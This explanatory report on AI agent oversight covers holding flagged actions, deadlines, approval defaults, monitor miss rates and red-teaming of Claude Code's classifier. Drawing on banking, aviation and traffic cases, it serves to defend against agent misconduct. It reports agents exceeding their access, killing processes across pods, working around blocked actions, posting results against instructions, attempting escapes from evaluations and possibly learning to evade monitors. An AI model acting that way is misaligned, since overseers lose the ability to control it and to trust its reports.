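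### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask the company's remote staff to confirm that they have chosen the safest option. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

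The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation came in a spike. Staff fell behind, and some of the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that videos showed several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

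City officials asked residents to stay off the roads. Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

Waymo blames the city-wide gridlock mainly on the outage and the number of dark signals. That is plausible, since police had to direct traffic by hand, but it is the company's own account. Waymo doesn't report how many requests the cars made or how long they waited, so it is hard to tell how much its cars contributed.

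#### Many cars, one queue

The confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. When a single car meets a broken signal, a person answers within seconds and nobody behind the car notices. In the blackout, the same fault affected cars all over the city at once, so staffing based on ordinary days was bound to be too low.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, points out that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats every car as a separate case. The car that has waited longest may be stuck behind other stopped cars, and answering it first would not get it moving.

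A paused software agent can hold up other agents. Suppose an agent pauses while it holds a lock on a database table, which stops other programs from changing the table. Fifty other agents need the table, so they stop too, and some of them raise flags. A reviewer who works through these in order of arrival may spend an hour on cases that would have disappeared once the first agent released its lock. An agent should release shared resources before it pauses, and the case file should list what else is waiting on the decision.

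Many of the questions in a blackout also have the same answer. Once somebody has confirmed that the power is out across a district, there is little reason to ask about each signal separately. Waymo is applying this in its main fix, which gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively".

This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often staff had corrected a car's plan. If they corrected one car in 10,000, the checks mostly added delay, but if it was one in 50, the cars will now make some of those mistakes unless the new information prevents them. Waymo hasn't published this figure.

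A fleet also needs a safe state that all its units can use at once. A thousand cars may not all find somewhere to park at the same time, even though a single car nearly always can. A company that plans to "pause all agents" in an emergency should check what happens when every agent saves its work to the same disk, and when they all resume together.

### Four ways for an agent to wait

Software usually has more options than a car. It can save an exact copy of its state, and it can often carry on with other work while somebody considers the disputed action. Designers mostly choose among four approaches:

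| Design | Works best when | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause and save state | The task is long and a reviewer will answer soon | The situation may change during the pause |
| Continue only reversible work | Much of the task doesn't depend on the disputed action | Later work may need redoing after a rejection |
| Block the action and let the agent find another route | False alarms are common and safer routes exist | The next route may be just as harmful |
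| End the task | The agent's aim is itself suspect, or a rerun is cheap | It loses useful work, often because of a false alarm |

Most people imagine that a system **pauses** at a human checkpoint. Pausing suits long tasks because abandoning one over a single command could lose a day's work. *Agent-Native Applications* cites a 25-hour run by OpenAI's coding agent Codex and projects on which Claude Code worked for several days.

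A long pause can make the reviewer's answer out of date. Suppose an agent asks at 14:00 to delete a storage volume that nothing uses. Another team connects a service to the volume at 15:30, and the reviewer approves the deletion at 16:00. The command is the same one the reviewer saw, but it now destroys live data. The software should recheck the facts behind an approval before acting on it.

The agent can do reversible work while it waits, but designers have to define "reversible" carefully. Editing a file under version control is reversible, but sending a draft to a colleague isn't, even if the colleague can delete it, because they may already have read it.

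### Block and continue in Claude Code

Auto mode in Claude Code combines the second and third designs. Its classifier allows local file changes in the project folder, read-only web requests, and the deletion of jobs the agent started earlier in the session. It blocks mass deletion in cloud storage and the permanent destruction of files that existed before the session. When it blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and carries on.

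The user sees a notification and can find the action in a list of recent blocks. If the block was a mistake, the user can approve the action and the agent may try it again. The main advantage over a prompt is that nobody has to answer straight away. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included at least one block. Those sessions would have waited for a person if every block had stopped the agent until somebody answered.

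Anthropic also uses auto mode internally and has described some of the actions that the mode stopped. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small units of computing work) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The second case suits this design well because an agent that learns it has asked for too much access has an obvious safer option, which is to ask for less.

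#### When the agent keeps getting blocked

Auto mode prompts the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Users can't change these limits. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

When a run is unattended, the system has nobody to prompt. The early version of auto mode ended such a run, but Anthropic's current documentation describes a design that still blocks the action and lets the agent keep working. Anthropic explains that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. If so, ending the run would waste a night's work over a false alarm. But if the blocks were correct, an agent that has tried to do something harmful several times continues with no person involved.

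A company can close this gap itself. Claude Code lets a company attach its own program to each denial, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. That program could count the denials in an unattended run and page somebody after the third.

#### Blocks that a user can't lift

Claude Code has two kinds of denial. The user can clear a *soft* denial by asking for the exact action. "Clean up the repo" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does, though only once unless the user makes it a standing permission. A *hard* denial remains in place even if the user asks for the exact action. By default, hard denials cover sending code or secrets to outside destinations, and a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

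Hard denials remove the temptation to approve an action just to dismiss a prompt. They also make some legitimate work inconvenient, so the category of actions they cover has to stay small.

Users can also set a condition in conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". The classifier then blocks deployments until the user lifts the condition, even if the agent believes somebody has finished the review. The classifier finds these conditions by rereading the conversation each time, so it may miss one if the software shortens a long session and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee. The longer an agent may have to wait, the more important it is to store the condition outside the conversation.

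#### When the classifier doesn't answer

When the classifier returns no verdict, for example because the connection times out, Claude Code denies the action. If Anthropic's servers do the checking, Claude Code can also stop the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict.

The system is more lenient with text. An agent can delegate work to a *subagent*, a second agent that reports back to it. The classifier checks the subagent's actions as they happen and reviews its work again at the end. If the classifier isn't available for that final review, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work. This seems sensible because the subagent's actions have already gone through the usual checks, and the main agent's next actions will too.

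### Ending the task

Anthropic uses a stricter design for evaluations. The classifier it introduced after the break-ins blocks the action, alerts a person, and ends the task. Anthropic says the classifier monitors for attempted escapes, aggressive probing of the test environment, and unexpected internet access. The company also asks outside evaluators to give their monitors the scope of the exercise and have them flag and end any run that goes outside it.

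Ending the task makes more sense in evaluations than in Claude Code. No customer is waiting for the result, evaluators run the same test many times, and they can repeat a run they stopped by mistake. They also often use models without the usual safeguards against hacking. If such a model has just tried to escape, letting it find "another route" would give it a second attempt.

Because the agent has stopped, the person who receives the alert can also read the whole record before deciding whether to restart the run.

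Anthropic also built a version for its training environments and modified it to avoid rewarding the model for evading the monitor. If the model always loses its score when the monitor catches an attempt but keeps it otherwise, training may favour attempts that the monitor misses. So a designer may have to respond to the same behaviour differently in training than in use.

#### Agents that work around a restriction

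Block and continue relies on the agent to choose a better route after a block. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude gives a reason to doubt that it will. According to Fortune, most of the behaviour in the report is what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and is changing its training to make them rarer. In its guidance for evaluators, it also warns that agents often look for other ways to complete a task when a target is offline or the task is impossible, so evaluators should confirm beforehand that each task has a solution.

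The risk that a harmful action gets through grows with the number of attempts the software allows. Suppose an agent pursues a harmful aim by a different route after each block, and the classifier misses 17% of such actions, the rate Anthropic reported for its early two-stage version. If the software ends the task after the first block, the chance is 17%. If it allows up to three attempts before it turns to a person, the chance is 1 − 0.83³, or 43%. With twenty attempts it would be about 98%.

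These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that each new route is as harmful as the last. In most coding sessions, the second route is probably harmless, such as a request for less access. The calculation better supports handling different kinds of blocks differently. An agent that used too broad a command can try again, but one that tried to leave its permitted environment probably shouldn't get to choose its next step.

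### How long to hold an action

An action can't wait forever, so each case needs a deadline and a default decision for when nobody answers in time. A simple rule compares the harm that holding an action might prevent with the cost of delay. Holding is worthwhile while

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *d* × *T*

Here *p* and *L* are again the probability of harm and the loss if the action runs, *d* is the hourly loss from delaying a harmless action, and *T* is the wait in hours. The left side is the average loss from letting the action run now, and the right side is the average loss from waiting, which counts only if the action was harmless.

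With *p* = 1%, *L* = $50,000 and *d* = $200, the left side is $500 and the right side is $198 for each hour. Holding therefore pays for waits of up to about 2.5 hours. Small changes in the inputs can change this a lot:

| Probability of harm | Loss | Hourly cost of delay | Holding pays for up to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | $50,000 | $200 | 15 minutes |
| 1% | $50,000 | $200 | 2.5 hours |
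| 1% | $50,000 | $2,000 | 15 minutes |
| 10% | $50,000 | $200 | 28 hours |
| 1% | $5,000,000 | $200 | 10.5 days |

The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer catches only a fraction *r* of harmful actions, the left side becomes *p* × *r* × *L*, which makes long waits harder to justify. In the main example, a reviewer who catches 20% justifies a wait of only about half an hour. The rule also treats every hour of delay as equally harmful, but delaying a payroll run might do no harm until Friday and a great deal afterwards.

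#### Two and a half hours is not a countdown

*T* is only the wait still to come, because the hours already spent waiting are lost whatever the system does next. The result therefore doesn't mean that the system should hold for 2.5 hours and then approve. If nobody has answered after 2.5 hours but the reviewer will be back from a meeting in ten minutes, holding costs another $33 on average and still guards against an average loss of $500.

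Sometimes holding a flagged action isn't worthwhile even for the first hour. If a monitor flags the action at 18:00 on Friday and the reviewer returns at 09:00 on Monday, the 63-hour wait would cost about $12,500 on average. In that case, the system should immediately page somebody else or apply the default decision.

#### Approve or cancel

The rule compares holding only with approving, but a system can also cancel the action. Like any block, cancelling costs (1 − *p*) × *B*, where *B* is the cost of a wrongful stop. In the main example, approving costs $500 on average, so cancelling is the cheaper default if *B* is below about $505.

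This also changes how long to hold. If *B* is $300 and delay costs $200 an hour, waiting more than 1.5 hours costs more than cancelling. For an agent that can rerun a cancelled command the next morning, *B* may be close to zero. In that case, the software should cancel quickly and let the agent do something else. Claude Code's "don't ask" mode does this by immediately denying any action that would otherwise prompt the user.

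### Silence as consent in British banking

Britain has a large-scale system in which silence eventually counts as consent. A bank that suspects a customer's money comes from crime may commit an offence by transferring it. It can first report its suspicion to the National Crime Agency and ask for a legal defence. The agency received over 57,000 such requests about money laundering in the financial year 2023/24, or about 225 per working day, according to its *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025).

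Section 335 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* sets the deadlines:

1. The agency has seven working days, starting on the first working day after the request. The bank must not make the transfer during this time.
2. If the bank hears nothing by the end, the law treats it as having consent.
3. If the agency refuses, a *moratorium* of 31 days begins, in which investigators can try to freeze or seize the money. A court can extend it.
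4. If the moratorium ends without such an extension, the law again treats the bank as having consent.

A refusal on the last day of the notice period can therefore hold up a customer's money for about six weeks, even if no court extends the moratorium. The customer can do little about it. The Court of Appeal has held that courts should not intervene during the notice period or the moratorium, according to *Money laundering*, an article on the ruling.

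The regime is stricter where the possible harm is greater. If the agency refuses a request about terrorist property, the refusal never lapses, and the bank has no defence until the agency grants one. The bank still has a defence if the agency doesn't reply within the first seven working days. To keep small cases out of the queue, banks don't need to ask about operating an account when the suspected criminal property is worth less than £3,000, though they still have to report the suspicion.

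#### What AI companies could copy

A bank can't get consent by sending in a vague request and waiting. It has to specify exactly what it wants to do, and the agency won't consider requests to do "either this or that". If the request lacks essential information, the agency can close it, and the waiting period starts again when the bank resubmits. An AI company could likewise start a case's deadline only once the case file is complete.

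Because the regime treats silence as consent, a refusal that goes astray looks just like an approval. The agency tries to phone with every refusal before it sends an email, and it advises banks to use a shared mailbox in case somebody is on leave. If an AI company adopted the same default, its software would approve every pending action when the messaging service failed. The software would be safer if it counted silence as consent only after confirming that the case had reached a reviewer's screen.

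The bank also cannot tell from the silence whether an officer has read the request and found no reason to refuse it, or whether nobody has read it yet.

If the agency stays silent, the bank must still decide whether to go ahead, so the decision doesn't pass to the suspected criminal. The agency stresses that a defence is not approval or clearance, and the bank faces penalties if it neglects its own legal duties. By contrast, when an AI agent's request expires and the software approves it, there may be no second decision-maker. A system closer to the British regime would return the expired request to the user who set the task, along with the monitor's reason for flagging it.

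### Market halts and automatic pull-ups

Under rules adopted after the "flash crash" of May 2010, US stock exchanges halt trading in all shares for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close. A 13% fall halts trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. The two shorter halts don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onward. In March 2020, the index triggered the 7% halt on four days but never reached the 13% threshold.

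Trading resumes by default after a halt, and nobody has to decide that the fall in prices was justified. This is more careful than approving an expired case, because the old orders don't simply go through. Traders can cancel orders during the halt, and the exchanges reopen with auctions that set new prices. An equivalent system for an AI agent would resume the agent after the pause, show it what has changed, and have it propose the action again.

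An announced hold can also backfire by changing the behaviour it was meant to contain. China introduced a similar rule for trading halts in January 2016, with thresholds of 5% and 7%. Trading closed early on two of the rule's first four days. Regulators then suspended it, partly because investors seemed to rush to sell before a halt could stop them.

When a fighter jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't respond, the system has to act by default. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which the US Air Force began to install in 2014, compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot hasn't pulled up by the last moment when the aircraft can still recover, the system levels the wings and climbs. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive while the instructor was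 still calling over the radio.

Here, the situation determines the deadline. The system leaves the decision to the pilot for as long as possible, and the pilot can override it. Its designers ranked not interfering with the pilot above preventing every crash, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The pilot loses a few seconds to a needless climb but dies if the system fails to make a necessary one.

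| Situation | Deadline | If nobody acts in time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British bank asks about suspicious money | 7 working days | The bank may go ahead |
| The agency refuses (money laundering) | 31 days, unless a court extends it | The bank may go ahead |
| The agency refuses (terrorist financing) | None | The refusal stands |
| S&P 500 falls 7% | 15 minutes | Trading resumes |
| F-16 is about to hit the ground | Last moment for recovery | The aircraft pulls up |
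| Claude Code in "don't ask" mode | None, because it never asks | The software denies the action |

Sometimes the software should act before a reviewer responds. If an agent is already copying customer records to an unknown server, the copying will continue while the software waits. The software should cut the connection first and ask afterwards, because a reviewer can restore a connection in a minute but can't get the records back.

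### When a backlog becomes permission

If the system approves any action that hasn't been reviewed by a deadline, everything gets through once reviewers fall far enough behind. The company then loses oversight just when it has the most suspicious activity. Anyone who can flood the queue can cause this deliberately.

The loss can be much larger than on an average day. With *p* = 1% and *L* = $50,000, five expired cases cost $2,500 on average. If a burst causes 400 cases to expire, the average cost rises to $200,000. A burst may also mean something has gone wrong, such as a faulty update that affects every agent. If this raises *p* to 10%, the average cost of those 400 cases is $2 million.

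The simplest response is to cancel every expired case. This fails closed, which is clearly right for irreversible actions with large losses. But a backlog then blocks escalated actions in general, much as Waymo's cars stood still because nobody had answered them. Staff who lose enough work this way will look for a way around the checks. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of permission prompts, were moving towards bypassing the checks entirely.

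Another option is to approve expired cases only when the action is easy to undo. That limits the loss in each case but not the total, since 400 small repairs can still take a week. Reviewing expired cases afterwards helps find the damage, but the same overloaded reviewers would have to do it.

A cap on total losses seems to be the best answer for cases in the middle. Suppose a company accepts up to $5,000 a day in average losses from cases that expire unread. If each approval loses $500 on average, the software can approve ten a day. It holds or cancels any beyond that and alerts a manager. The cap has no effect on an ordinary day with five expired cases. In a burst of 400, the software holds or cancels 390, and the manager can bring in more reviewers or pause the agents raising the flags.

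The cap is only as reliable as the estimates of *p* and *L*, and a faulty monitor could score all 400 cases as trivial. A limit on the number of unread approvals, such as 20 a day, is also worth having because it doesn't depend on those estimates.

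## Feeding decisions back into the controls

After a reviewer decides a case, the company can use the decision to improve its *upstream controls*, meaning the permissions, rules, prompts, thresholds and training that act before a case reaches a person. If it doesn't, its reviewers will keep seeing the same problem. How much the company can learn depends on what it records about each decision and which cases its reviewers see.

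### What to record

Take the agent that proposed deleting the storage volume orders-archive because somebody had labelled it "test". A useful record of the reviewer's decision has six parts:

| Field | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Verdict | Rejected |
| Reason | The label was out of date, and a live service uses the volume |
| Evidence seen | The user's request, the command and the access log, but not the list of backups |
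| Time taken | 4 minutes, on the 31st case of the shift |
| Action | The software cancelled the command, and the agent asked the user which volumes they meant |
| Later outcome | After 30 days, the service still reads from the volume |

The reason determines which control to change. An outdated label calls for better labelling, whereas the agent's instructions would need work if the user had never mentioned storage. The list of evidence shows whether a reviewer misread the access log or never received it. The time taken helps identify verdicts given without thought.

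Someone has to return to the case record later to fill in the outcome, which is often the only field that can show that a verdict was wrong or a remedy incomplete. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its results only to Slack but also submitted them to a public project on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. A case record that ended when the submission was closed would have omitted those citations.

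#### Why "approved" teaches so little

An approval may mean that the reviewer checked the action and found it safe, considered it acceptable just this once, or wanted the prompt to go away. In a badly designed log, it may also mean that the deadline passed and the action ran by default.

Suppose one routine prompt in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers approve every harmless one. If they also approve 86.4% of the harmful ones, as Anthropic's paid testers did, an approved action still has a 1 in 1,157 chance of being harmful, so approval adds almost no information. If reviewers instead caught 90% of harmful actions, that chance would fall to about 1 in 10,000. But the two groups would approve 99.99% and 99.91% of all prompts, respectively, and a manager who saw only those rates could easily think the groups were equally careful.

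### Where a decision can go

The rejected deletion could lead to a change in any of six controls:

| Control | Possible change | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permission | Remove agents' right to delete volumes outside their own project | Blocks some legitimate clean-ups |
| Rule | Block deletion of any volume that a live service has read in the past 30 days | Misses a volume that a service reads once a quarter |
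| Prompt | Instruct agents to check access logs before they propose a deletion | Agents may not follow it |
| Threshold | Escalate storage deletions at a lower risk score | Sends reviewers more cases |
| Monitor's training data | Add the case as a labelled example | One example changes little |
| Model's training | Build practice tasks in which labels are misleading | Slow, and hard to undo |

One case can justify changing a permission. If agents never needed the right to delete other projects' volumes, the company can remove that right after the first near miss.

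Adjusting a threshold requires much more evidence. If reviewers find one real problem among 20 flags just above the cut-off, the true share of real problems among such flags could be from almost zero to 25%. If they find three, it could be from 3% to 38%. These ranges overlap so much that a company adjusting its threshold after every small batch will mostly be reacting to chance.

Changing the model's training affects every user and every task, so it suits a mistake that turns up in many settings better than a local problem, such as one team mislabelling its storage.

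### OpenAI changes a prompt, then much more

IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI reported from its internal monitoring, in which a coding agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction before switching to an approach that complied. OpenAI concluded that its developer prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, had encouraged the behaviour. It revised the prompt's wording, and similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop.

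This case shows the value of recording a reason, because from the verdict alone OpenAI might have treated the problem as a fault in the model and tried to train it away. A prompt is also easy to change and to change back. But OpenAI gave no figure for the reduction, and an agent can still act against a prompt, so the company has to use permissions to enforce any restriction the agent must never get past.

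Later in 2026, OpenAI had to change several controls at once. It was testing a model that could work alone for very long periods, and that kept looking for ways around obstacles where earlier models had given up. After incidents that included the GitHub submission, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes:

- It turned the incidents into tests for the model.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, where its memory for them had been worse.
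- It built a monitor that reads the whole run, not just one action at a time, and that can pause the session and alert the user.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier failures with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the harmful actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

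Replaying old cases is a sensible minimum, since a fix should at least work on the incident that prompted it. But it is weak evidence about new cases, because OpenAI designed the safeguards with the old incidents in mind. The model also didn't always repeat its original behaviour, so a replay without problems could be due to chance. Lessons from one setting also protect another only if someone applies them there. The report of no serious circumvention covers ordinary internal use, whereas the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that July were running in an evaluation.

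### Find, fix and verify

A stronger test uses cases that the people who made the fix have never seen. Anthropic did this for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, with the help of Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. In a two-week pilot, the process ran as follows:

1. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked which ones the classifier missed.
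2. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations.
3. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.
4. Apollo tested the new version on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

On this held-out set, the classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

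If the old miss rate on the held-out attacks was also 12%, the first version missed 120 out of every 1,000. The new version would catch 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 that the first version caught, for a total of 78 misses, or about 8%. So most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. The 18 new misses are a reason to rerun old cases after every change, since a fix for one problem can bring back another.

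Anthropic doesn't report how the false-alarm rate changed during the pilot. A classifier can always miss fewer attacks by blocking more actions, so a company that copies this cycle should also test the new version on harmless actions. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed its attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

The exercise raised questions that more training data wouldn't answer. One, described in Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), is whether a monitor should block a risky change when the agent writes it or when the agent publishes it. Blocking early stops work that might never have done harm, while waiting leaves fewer chances to step in. Giving the monitor more context helps it judge, but also adds cost and delay and exposes it to malicious instructions hidden in the material. Apollo expects to repeat such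 exercises when a company ships a new monitor or when models become riskier. That seems right, because a result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

### A month without changes to training environments

Cases sometimes arrive faster than people can learn from them, as happened with the flawed training environments that led to the April 2026 freeze. Anthropic had also found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought, which it tries hard to avoid. It traced this to several misconfigurations in the software its environments shared, and found other problems there caused by years of untidy code.

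Reviewers can't fix a shared fault by judging one environment at a time, so Anthropic used the month to overhaul the whole system. One group of staff rebuilt the shared software and added safeguards against accidentally training on reasoning, while the people who had built each environment tested and repaired it. Every environment and its scoring must now follow a common specification, and Anthropic rebuilt the review process that certifies repaired environments for use.

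Stopping new arrivals is one of the few ways to clear a queue that grows faster than people can work through it. It also kept people from adding new flaws while others removed old ones. But it delayed new environments by a month, which a company under competitive pressure may be reluctant to accept.

It's unclear how well the freeze worked, because Anthropic hasn't published the share of environments that were still flawed afterwards, though it acknowledges that some flaws got past its monitors or its reviewers. Re-inspecting a random sample of certified environments would help estimate that share. If staff closely examined 300 and found no flaws, the true share of flawed ones would probably be below 1%.

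### The cases that nobody judges

All of these improvements began with a problem that somebody noticed, so they don't address the ones everybody missed. Researchers call this kind of gap in the data the *selective-labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a court that wants to predict which defendants will fail to appear for trial. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have appeared, so the court's records contain outcomes only for released defendants.

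Oversight of AI agents has two such gaps. Nobody reviews the actions the monitor doesn't flag, so its misses go unnoticed. And when a reviewer blocks an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm.

In the earlier example of a million actions a day, the monitor flags 9 of the 10 harmful ones and leaves 1 among about 999,000 unflagged actions. If staff audit 10,000 of these at random, at five minutes each, the audit takes about 833 hours and has about a 1% chance of finding the harmful one.

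An audit that finds no harmful actions also provides little reassurance. If 10,000 audited actions include no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, or about 300 harmful actions a day. With only 9 caught, the miss rate could be as high as 97%.

Retraining can make the monitor worse if engineers treat every unflagged action as harmless. Each harmful action it missed becomes an example of safe behaviour, and the monitor learns to miss that kind of action more reliably.

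#### Sampling just below the threshold

An audit finds more if it concentrates on actions that the monitor almost flagged. From 2007, investigators at U.S. Bank reviewed a sample of the activity that fell just short of the alert limits in the bank's anti-money-laundering software. In November 2011, bank staff concluded that over the past year an average of half the transactions in these samples had led to a suspicious activity report, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that collects these reports. At 19 large banks in 2017, only about 4% of ordinary alerts led to such a report.

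The bank had capped its alerts at a number its roughly 30 investigators could handle. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead ended the tests in April 2012. A later search of part of the period led to more than 2,000 overdue reports, on transactions worth over $700 million, and FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty.

The method had worked, but managers used their authority to ignore it. A company can make this harder by deciding before a test what result will trigger a change and who must make that change. For example, it could commit to lowering the threshold or hiring reviewers if more than 5% of the sample is harmful.

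But this kind of sampling can't find a harmful action that the monitor rated entirely safe, or one that never reached the monitor. U.S. Bank also let people who weren't its customers send money through its branches, and those transfers didn't go through the monitoring software, so no test near a threshold would have found them.

#### Reweighting the sample

A sample that favours suspicious cases overstates how common harm is. The standard correction is to weight each case by one divided by its chance of selection. If staff review a tenth of the near misses, each harmful one they find counts as ten.

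The correction becomes unstable when the chance of review is small. Suppose staff also review 1,000 of the roughly 989,000 actions that scored well below the threshold, so each one stands for 989. On most days they will find nothing. If the day's one missed action is in the sample, they will estimate that there were 989. The estimates are right on average, but it would take years of samples before the average was reliable.

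Reweighting also requires that every kind of action has some chance of review, and that selection depends only on information in the record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs versions of both assumptions for exact estimates. If reviewers pick cases on a hunch, the weights will be wrong. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail on this problem even when the record contains everything relevant. It suggests filling in some of the missing labels from cases on which experts consistently agree. This is reasonable if the experts are right, but it would copy any mistake they share.

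Differences between reviewers can help with the other gap, the unknown outcomes of blocked actions. If a company assigns cases at random to a strict reviewer and a lenient one, the lenient reviewer will allow some actions that the strict one would have blocked, and the company can see what happens. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes this idea but calls the assumptions needed for an exact answer overly strong. The method also can't help with actions that every reviewer would block, and no company should allow a dangerous deletion just to learn its effects.

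#### Planted cases and outside reports

Planted cases make up for the shortage of real problems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example with 1,000 items, of which 20 are defective. An ordinary sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one of them moves the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. If a company plants 40 defects, each miss moves it by only 2.5 points.

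The company knows the right answer to each planted case, so it can measure the monitor's misses and the reviewers' misses separately. It has to make sure the harmful action can't run and the case doesn't enter the training data that the test is supposed to check. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases if these look tidier than real ones.

The main limit is that a company can plant only the kinds of harm it has thought of. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says the test is easier than real use in several respects. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI can't yet confidently measure what the monitor misses on real traffic without more tests of this kind.

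Reports from outside can reveal problems that nobody imagined, such as the contractors' unauthorised access that an outsider reported to Anthropic. Like employees' reports, they tend to cover visible harm, and they often arrive late.

These methods work best together, with most of the effort spent on planted cases and near misses. A small random sample is still worth keeping because it is the only one of the four methods that doesn't depend on someone's idea of where the problems are.

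### Feedback that makes controls worse

#### Bad verdicts become training labels

A monitor trained on reviewers' verdicts also learns the reviewers' mistakes. Suppose reviewers judge the 1,009 actions flagged each day, of which 9 are harmful, and they catch 8 of the 9 but wrongly reject 5% of the 1,000 harmless ones. The training data then contain 58 actions labelled harmful, 50 of them wrongly.

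Having a second reviewer check only the rejected cases would take about five hours. If that reviewer is equally accurate but makes mistakes independently, about 7 correct labels and 2 or 3 wrong ones remain. This is a large improvement for little work, although two tired reviewers with the same habits will often make the same mistake.

Mistakes that follow a pattern do more damage than random ones. If one team's agents always run at the end of a shift, when reviewers approve almost everything, the monitor may learn to treat this team's actions as safe. If reviewers distrust a team, they may reject more of its agents' actions. The monitor then starts to flag that team more often, which seems to confirm the reviewers' suspicion. If the system records who made each decision and when, engineers can look for such patterns before they train on the data.

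#### Old alerts hide new problems

Suppressing repeated alerts saves reviewers a lot of time, but U.S. Bank went too far with it. Once an account had triggered an alert, the software's rules created no new alert on it for 90 days, however suspicious the later activity was. This was true even if the first alert had led to a report, so an account that had already proved suspicious got less scrutiny. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three rules in 2013 found that the policy had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that would have been productive.

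A "don't ask again" button can do the same thing for an AI agent. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had clicked it for shell commands or had used the mode that bypasses permission checks. A user who is tired of approving one harmless script may also permit any later changes to that script.

A safer rule suppresses alerts only for the same action on the same target, expires after a fixed time, and never applies when the first alert was correct. Another option is to keep every alert but make the serious ones look different. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In the 30 minutes before the collision, the tower's conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controllers' transmissions. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites research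 suggesting that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances. The NTSB, the US accident investigator that Homendy chairs, recommended alerts that vary with the severity of the conflict.

#### Training a model against its monitor

If developers train a model by lowering its score whenever a monitor flags its behavior, the model may learn to behave badly in ways the monitor doesn't flag. Anthropic tried to avoid this risk when it adapted its classifier for training.

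If that happens, the monitor becomes less useful and the model is no safer, but the company may believe the model has improved because the number of flags falls. Training on the model's written reasoning has a similar risk, because the model may keep its intentions but stop writing them down. OpenAI's monitor reads that reasoning, so this would weaken one of its main sources of evidence.

It is usually better to remove whatever rewarded the bad behaviour than to penalise the model for getting caught. Anthropic's repair of flawed environments and OpenAI's training on remembering instructions both take this approach. A company can also keep at least one monitor whose verdicts never influence training. If the other monitors flag fewer problems while this one finds as many as before, the model has probably learned to evade the other monitors.

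### What aviation and banking do with reports

Much of what a company needs to know will reach it only if people who see something go wrong choose to report it. Aviation and banking have collected such reports for decades, in very different ways.

#### Pilots who report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

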